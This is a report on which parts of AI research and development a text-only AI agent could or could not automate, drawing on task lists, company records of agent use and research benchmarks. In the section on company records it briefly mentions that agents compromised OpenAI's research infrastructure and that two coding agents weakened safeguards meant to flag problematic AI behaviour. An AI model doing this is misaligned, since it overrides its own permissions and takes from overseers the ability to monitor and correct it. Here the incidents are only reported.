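# Which parts of AI research and development a text-only system could not automate

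## What "text-only" means, and what work goes into building AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that produces better AI systems: finding research ideas, writing code, running the large computers that train the models, and making the chips inside those computers. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, mostly in text. They read code and documents, write commands, and read the output. The question is which parts a system limited to text could not take over, however capable it became, because the work requires seeing or physically handling things.

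Nearly everything an AI researcher does in a day already happens through a keyboard. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls AI R&D "a primarily digital domain" and gives this as one reason why it may be automated before most other work. But every experiment also runs on machines that people have to build, install, cool and repair. A researcher can go a year without touching these machines, but if nobody maintained them, they would gradually fail and leave less hardware for research. Counting the tasks that happen in text is therefore not enough to tell how much of AI R&D a text-only system could automate. The physical work might hold up everything else, or it might be easy to hand to someone else.

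### What counts as a text-only system

A text-only system receives and produces only text, which here includes prose, source code, numbers, tables, error messages and commands for a computer to run. It does not receive images, sound or video, and it does not control motors. Each kind of signal, such as text, images or sound, is called a modality, and a model that can take in images as well as text is multimodal.

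Capable text-only models exist. In April, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) published a model card for its two V4 models that lists text as their only modality. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In August, the company added an experimental version that takes images, built on the smaller V4 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). A model family that starts as text-only may therefore not stay that way.

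People use "text-only" for three quite different arrangements:

- A model that only converses. It can propose an experiment and write the code, but a person has to run the code and paste the result back.
- An agent with a command line. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the output returns as text, and the model decides what to do next.
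- An agent with a command line and translation tools. A translation tool is a separate program that turns an image or a sensor reading into words or numbers. Typically the agent passes along the location of an image file and a question, and gets a written description back. The model itself still handles only text, though the tool usually has a vision model inside it.

From here on, "text-only system" means the agent with a command line unless stated otherwise. A model that only converses would make the question too easy, since it couldn't run even a trivial experiment without a connection to a computer. Much of the relevant work also happens on the command line. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, describes Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI as agents whose main interface is the raw shell, the program that interprets typed commands.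 The models behind these products can also take images, so the text-only system is roughly equivalent to one of these agents without image input.

A text-only system loses less at a command line than it would elsewhere. *Terminal Agents* (Bi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of command-line agents, points out that a terminal returns program output, error messages, logs and exit codes (numbers that indicate whether a program succeeded) as text. An agent using a graphical interface has to infer much of the same information from the screen layout.

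The line between having translation tools and lacking them is blurry, because an agent with a command line and internet access can often install a program that describes images or write a script that measures the pixels. Often it can skip the image altogether. Instead of looking at a chart, for example, it can read the numbers the chart was drawn from, which are usually in a nearby file. How much is lost through these workarounds varies by task and is one of the main things to find out.

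### The layers of AI R&D

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI R&D at a leading company into more than sixty tasks. A coarser division into eight layers is enough to show where the physical work is. The top four layers roughly follow the stages in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), and the other four cover the underlying hardware.

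1. Choosing and designing experiments. Researchers come up with ideas, decide which ones deserve computing time, and work out how to test them.
2. Writing code and building datasets. They write and debug the programs an experiment needs, and collect or generate data for training and evaluation.
3. Running training. They spread a run across many machines and watch it for signs of failure, which on large runs involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.
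4. Analysing results. They compare runs, draw charts and look for patterns, and what they find suggests the next experiments.
5. Operating clusters. A cluster is thousands of processors wired together to train or run a model, and its staff keep it healthy, busy and quick to recover when something breaks.
6. Designing chips. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon draw up the blueprints for AI chips, and most designers then send them to another firm for production, as Epoch AI explains in an overview of the industry.
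7. Manufacturing chips. A factory fabricates the circuits at close to the scale of atoms, and a further step, packaging, joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. The think tank IAPS separates design, fabrication and packaging in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.
8. Building data centres and power supply. The chips need networking, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land, all of which Epoch AI counts separately from the cost of the chips themselves.

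No single point on the list divides computer work from physical work. Operating a cluster takes both typed commands and hands-on work with hardware. Chip design comes below it on the list but happens almost entirely on computers.

The layers also run at very different speeds. Chan and colleagues note in their paper on the intelligence explosion that an improved AI system can be put to work on R&D almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. Replacing a cable and building a chip factory both need hands, but grouping them as "physical work" would hide the difference in how long they take, so any useful test has to account for time.

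### A test in three questions

For any task in any layer, one can ask:

1. Can the needed information go into text, well enough and fast enough?
2. Can a command carry out the action?
3. If not, can a person or an existing machine do it on written instructions, and how much time does that cost?

A task faces a *perception barrier* when the information it needs can't be put into text well enough or fast enough. A temperature reading can be written down without loss, but the look of a slightly scorched connector is hard to describe, and a text-only system learns of the smell of burnt insulation only if a person reports it. Even good descriptions can arrive too slowly. A new one every few seconds is enough for reading a chart, but too slow for guiding a hand that is pressing a part into its socket.

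A task faces an *action barrier* when it requires moving, making or measuring something physical and no command will do it. Commands can restart a server, cut the power to a rack, order a spare part or send a finished chip design to a factory. They work wherever somebody has already set up a machine to carry them out.

Giving a system vision may remove a perception barrier but not an action barrier, because even a model that sees perfectly can't pull out a cable unless it also controls a robot. Much of what a text-only system couldn't do in a data centre is therefore also impossible for a multimodal model without a body, so the lack of images doesn't explain those limits.

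*Delegated physical work* is physical work that people or existing machines carry out on written instructions from an AI. It falls short of full automation, since a person may still be doing the job, but it can let the work continue despite a barrier. The person can also help with perception, acting as a slow and expensive translation tool by reporting what they see in writing ("the plug in port 14 looks melted").

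No task is impossible for a text-only system once it can delegate. It could "build" a data centre by writing to contractors, much as executives do now. This is why the question about delegation includes the time required. For a physical task, a yes or no is much less informative than an estimate of how long the step takes, how many people it needs, and whether everything else has to wait for it.

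### A worked example: the loss jumps

Suppose an agent is monitoring a large training run. At every step, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and writes it to a log. The loss falls smoothly for days, then jumps.

A human engineer would probably notice this jump on a chart. The agent can find it in the log, where a large number follows a column of small ones. Common causes include a bad batch of data, an unstable training setting, a bug, and faulty hardware. The agent can investigate each of these with commands, for example by printing the batch, reading recent code changes, or rerunning the same step on other machines.

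Faulty processors sometimes produce wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected such faults into the matrix multiplications of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. Some faults caused short spikes in the loss, and others pushed the model's parameters permanently off course. They then built a detector for potentially harmful updates and found that recomputing the latest training step could effectively undo the damage. They tested this on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Both the detection and the recomputation consist entirely of numbers and commands.

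If the problem recurs, someone has to find the faulty machine. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how engineers at Meta did this on a run with about 32,000 GPUs. In one case, the values of 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly rose above ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to trace them to the server that held them, then confirmed with diagnostic programs that the server was faulty. Such investigations took between several hours and several days, and they call these problems difficult to debug, but the steps they describe require looking only at data. *L4* (2025) studied 428 failures of large training jobs, found that hardware faults were the most common root cause, and proposed diagnosing failures by automated analysis of the logs.

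Once the agent knows which server is faulty, it can remove that server from the job and restart from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state). Up to this point, the task passes the test on both information and action.

Now suppose the cause is a burnt-out network cable. This example is a little contrived, since a bad cable is more likely to stall a run than to distort its loss curve, but Meta's record of interruptions does include cables and switches. The agent can see from error counts that a link has failed. It may not be able to tell whether the cable, the plug or the port is faulty, which is a modest perception barrier. It can't replace the cable, which is an action barrier. It can write a ticket that names the rack and the port, and a technician can then find and replace the faulty part.

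How much time the project loses depends mostly on whether the run has to wait for the repair. Salpekar and colleagues describe keeping a few spare GPUs to replace failed ones, which avoids a search for replacements that could otherwise take up to five minutes. With spares available, the run can resume before anyone replaces the failed cable, and the repair can happen that afternoon or the next day. The spares would run out if repairs stopped altogether, so in this example the project can't go weeks without the physical step, although a delay of minutes makes almost no difference.

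Some hardware faults never show up in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined a machine whose faults consistently disturbed its calculations while its loss stayed identical to that of a healthy machine. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes a related failure in which training continues without any invalid numbers but the loss settles too high. Such faults are hard to detect for people and text-only systems alike. A person looking at the loss curve would miss the first fault, and could recognise the second only by knowing where the loss should have settled. Further numerical comparisons can expose these faults. *LLM-PRISM* measures how far the parameters of a faulty run drift from those of a clean one, and Meta's engineers repeat identical training on many servers and look for the one whose results differ.

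### Impossible in text, or merely hard

The same distinction applies to research judgement, a much bigger part of AI R&D, which involves deciding which idea is worth a month of a cluster's time. The inputs to that decision can all be text, including papers, past results, code and budgets, and the output is a sentence. Research judgement passes the three questions without delegation.

People still make most of the decisions about what AI research to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text its agents produced, but this is weak evidence about their ability, since a plan takes few words compared with the code that implements it. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They expected idea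 generation to be harder to automate than engineering, and the obstacles they named were reasoning, novelty and reliability.

Obstacles of this kind can shrink without any new modality. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ready-made ideas is much easier than setting a research agenda, but it does require judgement.

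Performance also varies widely between tasks that are entirely textual. OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October 2026 its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, and in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Neither task requires sight or physical action, so the 25% rate is not evidence of what text-only systems can't do.

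In one case, it is hard to tell a perception barrier from a failure of judgement. An experienced researcher looking at a chart may notice an odd shape that nobody had thought to compute, while a text-only system with the same data might never compute the number that would reveal it. If the same system would do better when it could see the chart, the problem is perception; otherwise it is judgement. Experiments can test this.

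## Task lists, interviews and records of agent use inside AI companies

One way to find out how much AI R&D depends on sight and physical work is to list the tasks people at AI companies do and check each one. Epoch AI published such a list in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since used parts of it to measure AI's share of their own research work. The resulting records are informative about typed work but hardly cover physical work, partly because of how the companies collected them.

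### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation in the United States usually start from O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills each one requires. Its nearest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI objects that almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description. The description is even less useful for separating typed work from manual work, since rewriting a scheduling program and replacing a dead network card both fit it. If the task were rated 80% automated, readers couldn't tell which part was left.

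Epoch AI's replacement covers only AI R&D. Its three authors drew it up from a literature review and brainstorming, and published it in a newsletter whose posts, Epoch AI notes, don't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. Their main concern was that people who forecast when AI will automate AI research tend to extend trends in whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that models can complete. But a model that can adapt a small, old language model to a new purpose may still be unable to coordinate five projects at once in a million-line codebase. A task list makes it easier to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

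The list has six categories, which follow the research cycle. OpenAI describes them roughly like this:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and other people's work.
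- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category has its own inputs and outputs. The Run category, for instance, might start with a benchmark and its supporting code and end with a set of results. It has three subcategories: monitoring runs, hardware infrastructure operations, and inference reliability engineering, which means keeping finished models stable and fast while people use them. The bottom level has more than sixty tasks, which a companion document describes with examples.

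Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely around decisions that require "taste", such as whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI will make such decisions. It considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development instead, but writing code for experiments would then have appeared under every stage.

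Each task has a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as lookups or polishing a write-up, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists: it speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: it does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
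| 4 | Leads: it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Works autonomously, end to end, with little or no human involvement |

When a training script has a bug, an engineer using an agent at level 3 might ask it to test one suspected cause, then use the result to decide what it should test next. At level 4, the engineer would ask the agent to get the script working and would then review the fix.

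The scale is a poor fit for physical work that an AI delegates to people. At its intermediate levels, a person directs the work and the AI carries it out, but when an AI finds a bad cable and writes a ticket for a technician, the roles are reversed. One rater might give this a 2 because a person does the essential step, and another might give it a 4 because the AI does everything else. A forecaster couldn't learn from either rating how long the technician takes, which is what affects the pace of research.

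A low rating also doesn't show why people are still involved. The AI may be unable to do physical work, it may lack judgement, or the company may want a person to approve the result. Learning anything about text-only systems from these ratings requires looking at the task itself.

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and adds that an automated research process might not need every task on the list. For example, people write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, but AI systems might communicate in other ways. Some visual work might also be unnecessary. Researchers draw charts partly because people are bad at reading long columns of numbers, and two AI systems could exchange the numbers directly. So a task that requires vision today is an obstacle for a text-only system only if the research still needs that task or a substitute that also requires vision.

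### Which tasks need more than text

The table below classifies the items on the list using the three questions about information, commands and delegation. Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI made this classification. The classification assumes an agent with a command line and no translation tools. The rows under Run use Epoch AI's subcategories, with hardware operations split in two, and the other rows follow OpenAI's short descriptions.

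| Part of the list | Can the information go into text? | Can a command do it? | If not, who can do it, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: priorities and resources | Yes | Yes; the output is a written decision | |
| Design: ideas and specifications | Yes, apart from some diagrams | Yes | |
| Build: code | Yes | Yes | |
| Build: datasets | Text and numbers, yes; images, sound and video need a translation tool | Yes, for data that already exists | People, if someone has to record new data in the physical world; often days or longer |
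| Run: monitoring runs | Yes, from logs | Yes | |
| Run: hardware operations, typed part | Mostly, from sensor readings and error counts | Yes | |
| Run: hardware operations, hands-on part | Partly; visible damage is hard to describe | No | A technician with a written ticket; perhaps hours if staff and spares are on site, longer otherwise |
| Run: inference reliability | Yes | Yes, unless hardware needs repair | A technician, as above |
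| Analyze: experiments | Mostly; the underlying numbers can often replace a chart | Yes | |
| Analyze: models | Yes for text models; image and video output needs a translation tool | Yes | |
| Analyze: deployment and other people's work | Mostly; screenshots and figures in papers may lose detail | Yes | |
| Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions | Mostly; spoken meetings need a transcript | Yes | |

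Only the hands-on part of hardware operations consists entirely of work that can't be done by typing commands. Much of the subcategory is typing, as in the earlier example of the faulty server, and the rest involves swapping parts and reseating cables. Under Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks, the two parts should be listed separately, because the typed part could be automated years before the hands-on part. If the typed part were at level 4 and the hands-on part at level 0, a combined rating of 2 would not describe either part accurately.

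The perception problems mostly arise where the research material consists of images or sound, so a company that trains only text models would rarely run into them. A company that trains a video generator has to judge whether the videos look right, and a text-only system would have to rely on another model's description of them. It could learn from the description that a hand has six fingers, but it would be more likely to miss a faint flicker, because the description might leave it out.

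The number of rows is weak evidence of how much the physical work matters. A data-centre operator writing the same list might have filled half of it with repairs. None of the six categories covers chip manufacturing or data-centre construction, because the list describes the research workflow of an AI company. It supports a fairly confident conclusion that nearly all of that workflow is done through text or could be, but not that the same is true of everything the workflow depends on.

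### What researchers name as hard

For Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen asked eight researchers in 2024 what their work consisted of and which parts AI might automate. The interviews are old by the standards of this field. At the time, several groups were building tests of AI research ability piecemeal, choosing tasks that seemed intuitively relevant, and Owen wanted a firmer basis for such tests. The researchers named reasoning, novelty and reliability as obstacles to automation, but not sight or manual work.

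Owen's interviews are decent evidence about what the eight researchers did themselves, but weak evidence about the hardware they relied on. A researcher whose jobs run smoothly has little reason to think about the person who replaced a power supply overnight, and Owen didn't set out to interview that person. Eight interviews are also too few to establish how common a view is, and the researchers had in mind models much weaker than today's.

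More recent accounts from inside companies also point to typed work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by 2026 human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, because the company's model, Claude, was producing code faster than people could check it. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. Code review consists of reading code and deciding whether to accept it, which can be done without images or physical work.

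After code generation sped up, the first constraint people ran into within Anthropic's research organisation was another text task. Anthropic would probably notice a bottleneck among its programmers sooner than one among its suppliers, so this is weaker evidence about constraints outside the research organisation.

### OpenAI's records of agent use

For its September report, OpenAI counted the tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) its researchers' coding agents used and sorted them by Epoch AI's categories. In January, the largest share went to research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs.

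Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up the difference. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the research infrastructure. A coding agent can only fix what it can reach by typing, so a fair amount of the trouble that researchers used to bring to colleagues must have been fixable without physical work on hardware.

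Token counts are still a poor guide to what limits research. High-level planning uses very few tokens, and a repair ticket would use even fewer. A server might be out of use until the next morning, but a chart of tokens by category would count only the text of the ticket, which might be fifty words long.

Total usage has grown very fast. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, 62% above September, according to EconoTimes. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, and all of these figures measure inputs to research. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than usage because research has many potential bottlenecks.

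OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

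In the November figures, a success means the agent completed the task without human help. EconoTimes reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So in October agents still failed at, or needed help with, slightly more than half of the shorter tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones.

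The kind of help people gave matters a lot. OpenAI describes it as steering, and people normally steer a coding agent by typing to it. If so, whatever the agent lacked could fit into a message. In some cases the researcher may have been describing something visible on a chart, and so acting as a tool for turning images into text. More often, presumably, the message corrected a mistake or settled a choice. Sorting a sample of the messages by whether the person had seen something the agent could not would measure the perception barrier fairly directly.

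### Anthropic's index

Anthropic instead tried to rate all of its AI R&D, including work that no agent had touched. It introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two measurements cover the oversight of agents and the division of computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, including 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator assigned each a level from 0 to 5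 on Epoch AI's scale.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August (level 4), up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5. So at least 64% was at level 3, where AI does large chunks of the work but people make the decisions and put the pieces together.

There is no good reason to assume that the remaining 10% or less is physical work. A task can be below level 3 because it involves confidential negotiations or because nobody has handed it to an agent. The sample also came from written records, so it includes replacing a cable only if someone wrote about it in a place that Anthropic searched. Physical work could therefore be almost absent from the 15,000 tasks, including the 10%.

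Anthropic describes these measurements as prototypes, and the 26% figure depends heavily on where the Claude evaluator drew the line between levels 3 and 4. If a fifth of the work it rated level 3 belonged at level 4, the figure would rise to roughly 39%. If a third of the work it rated level 4 belonged at level 3, the figure would fall to about 17%. The rise since February is easier to trust than the exact level, because a constant bias in the ratings would be unlikely to produce an increase from less than 1% to 26%.

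The absence of any work at level 5 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because level 5 requires little or no human involvement and both companies keep people involved on purpose. IT之家 reports that automated monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that training depended on, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply. A more capable agent, or one that could see and handle objects, would not have removed these human steps, because they exist as a result of the companies not fully trusting the agents.

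### The gap between 79% and 25%

OpenAI's agents completed 79% of their run-monitoring tasks without help, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing serving code. Both kinds of work are done by typing, so if missing senses or hands were the main thing holding agents back, the two rates should be closer. This suggests that missing senses or hands don't explain the gap, though that inference could be wrong in several ways.

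The models behind OpenAI's coding agents accept images, so some of the 79% for monitoring might depend on looking at charts. A text-only system might do worse, so the 79% shouldn't be applied to it directly. A lack of image input doesn't explain the 25% for serving code, though, because the agents could use images for that work too and still mostly failed without help.

Serving code also depends more on hardware than most code does, because it has to answer many users at once and make good use of particular chips. Engineers therefore need to know what the chips are doing. They find out by running the code under load and reading measurements of speed, memory use and errors, all of which a command can return as text. If the code is slow, they then edit it.

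Third, the two rates may not measure comparable things. Monitoring tasks may be shorter. An agent that correctly reports no problems in a healthy run may be credited with a success, while serving code has to work under demanding conditions. Researchers may also give agents routine monitoring but ask them for help with serving code only when stuck. Any of these could account for much of the gap, and I would guess some do. None involves eyes or hands, so the inference holds even if the comparison is unfair.

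This inference is narrow, however, because people don't ask coding agents to do physical tasks such as replacing a power supply. The data therefore contain no tasks that require hands and can't be used to measure how much hands matter. Similarly, in a sample of basketball players who are all exactly two metres tall, differences in skill would explain all the variation in performance even if height were very important.

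Success without help has doubled since March on the two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, which suggests that much of what had blocked agents on typed work was temporary. But this evidence is similarly limited to typed work. Progress on these tasks would not enable a text-only system to make physical repairs, such as moving a cable.

### How far to trust the records

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise between March and October doesn't measure a change in ability alone. Researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks agents are good at and stop assigning the others, which would exaggerate the improvement.

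AI systems also made many of the judgements. OpenAI used a classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's share of the work. This makes it feasible to process thousands of tasks, but a grader may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades. In September, OpenAI also excluded uncertain outcomes, which probably skews the measured tasks towards work that is easy to check, such as writing a program that has tests. Work such as choosing a research direction is more likely to be left out, because its value may stay unclear for months.

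The choice of which people to study matters most for physical work. OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, as any member of its research organisation, including some who build research infrastructure or manage projects. This definition still leaves out the employees of chip factories and construction firms and, if OpenAI rents a cluster, the technicians who work for the owner. An AI company could automate every task in its research organisation and still depend on all of these people.

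Outsiders can check only some of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on AI R&D automation as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

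Even with such access, outside reviewers and the company can still disagree. The evaluation organisation METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A published figure such as 26% should therefore have wide error bars, since even people with this much access could not settle how far automation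 has gone.

### Physical work as a supply of computing power

Company records cover one aspect of the physical layers, the amount of computing power available. OpenAI calls it a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown since 2025. Because agent use and computing power increased together, it is not possible to tell from the figures how much each contributed.

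On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. This quick shift suggests that OpenAI had more experiments worth running than chips to run them on, though a company that has already paid for chips will also want to use them for less valuable work rather than leave them idle.

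In a survey that EconoTimes describes, OpenAI asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, this means the two losses would be about equally bad. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, but these are consistent with the idea that people who work all day in text would quickly notice a shortage of hardware.

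These findings connect the two kinds of work. Chip manufacturing helps determine how many experiments a research organisation can run, but a list of the organisation's tasks doesn't include it.

### Metrics that might catch what task lists miss

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, proposed metrics for AI R&D automation because existing data consisted mainly of capability benchmarks. These benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and they can't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety or whether oversight keeps pace. The proposed metrics include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert controls, and the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital.

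Data on how researchers spend their time could help locate a bottleneck. If coding shrank to an hour a day and staff spent the rest waiting for machines or chasing suppliers, that would suggest physical work had become the constraint. OpenAI's November report includes a section on how its researchers allocate their time. Such figures need careful reading, because staff move between kinds of work for many reasons. Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. The company linked this to new hires, staff changing teams, and a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes.

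In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such incidents give companies a reason to keep people checking typed work that agents could otherwise complete alone.

The capital share is the part of spending that goes to things like chips rather than wages. It should rise if AI replaces staff, although it would also rise if chips became more expensive. The wages of a technician on the company's payroll count as labour, but the wages of the people who made the chips are included in the price of the chips, which counts as capital. A company with no researchers left could therefore report a capital share close to 100% while thousands of people at its suppliers still did physical work.

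## Benchmarks of AI research, and what they leave out

Company records reflect which tasks researchers chose to give agents, and those choices depend on trust and habit as well as the agents' ability. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every agent the same task under the same conditions. A benchmark of AI research usually has four parts: a task, a computer with processors for running experiments, a time limit, and a program that scores the result, often against the work of human experts. Researchers can rerun it cheaply whenever a new model comes out. But the format only suits work that can be done entirely on a computer and given a numerical score.

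### What the agent receives

The six tasks that Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Singularity-Bench*, set for agents cover different parts of building an AI agent. In the first task, the agent designs and trains a language model from scratch. It receives:

- a goal, which is to predict unseen text as accurately as possible
- a basic version of nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models
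- 8.0 million web documents, already split into tokens
- a user account in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with four Nvidia GB300 GPUs
- 12 hours

It gets no trained model to start from and no internet access, so it can't download somebody else's solution.

In a typical attempt, the agent would first read the code, edit it and launch a short trial run. The terminal prints the loss and the number of tokens processed per second. The agent has to use these figures to decide how large a model to train, because a larger model can learn more but processes less text in 12 hours. Faster code eases that trade-off, so the agent may spend the first hours only on speeding up the code. At the end it submits a checkpoint.

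The scoring program then measures the model's perplexity on 4,007 documents the agent had no access to. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts text better. To catch cheating, the program also makes the model complete 500 passages and rejects any model that gets none right. The baseline is a published human recipe, which Zhou and colleagues ran on the same hardware for the same 12 hours.

The agent receives only text and files that a program can read, and it uses the GPUs only through commands. People had to install, connect and cool the GPUs before the timed task began, but this work does not affect the score.

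Other benchmarks give the agent much the same things. PostTrainBench provides a base model, a target test, a way to run that test and limited computing power, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides a task description, a codebase, the baseline's results and a list of files the agent may edit.

### Results up to late 2026

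Three older benchmarks set the all-text pattern. MLE-bench compares agents with the human entrants in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. RE-Bench has seven research engineering problems that human experts also attempted under time limits. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate published AI research. It is a partial exception because papers contain figures, but most of what an agent needs from a paper is in the prose, equations and tables.

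PostTrainBench covers post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Agents have ten hours on one H100 GPU. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (2026) put the best agent at 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official versions, which the models' own developers had post-trained. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) gave separate results for three base models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the March ones, which also cover other models. On Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol was nine points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

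The remaining gap varies by task. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at calling software functions (93.5% against 84%) but scored far lower on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%). Both tests consist of text, so the ability to process images can't explain the difference.

FML-bench has 18 tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness. The same software edits the code and runs the experiments for every agent, so the agent only chooses what to try next. Zou and colleagues ran six agent designs on the same model, GPT-5.4, for 100 steps per task. The best design improved the score by an average of 19.3% of its full range, which would be about 19 percentage points on a task scored by accuracy. A much simpler design that keeps any change that helps averaged 19.2%. The benchmark measures search strategy more than the ability of current models, but it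 is one of the few that test the choice of experiments separately from the coding.

The strongest result so far is on Singularity-Bench, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks. It scored 1.25 on the overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. The tasks include serving a 320-billion-parameter model and building reinforcement learning software, both of which take human engineering teams a long time to do well.

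Results on Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* are more mixed. On one task, Claude Fable 5.2 trained a small language model that beat a published human result, although that result dates from 2019. On another, agents had 30 hours and 16 GPUs to make a model better at financial research. Only seven of the 27 models tested succeeded. Several made the model they were training much worse, and GPT-5.5 lowered its score from 35.4% to 1.5%.

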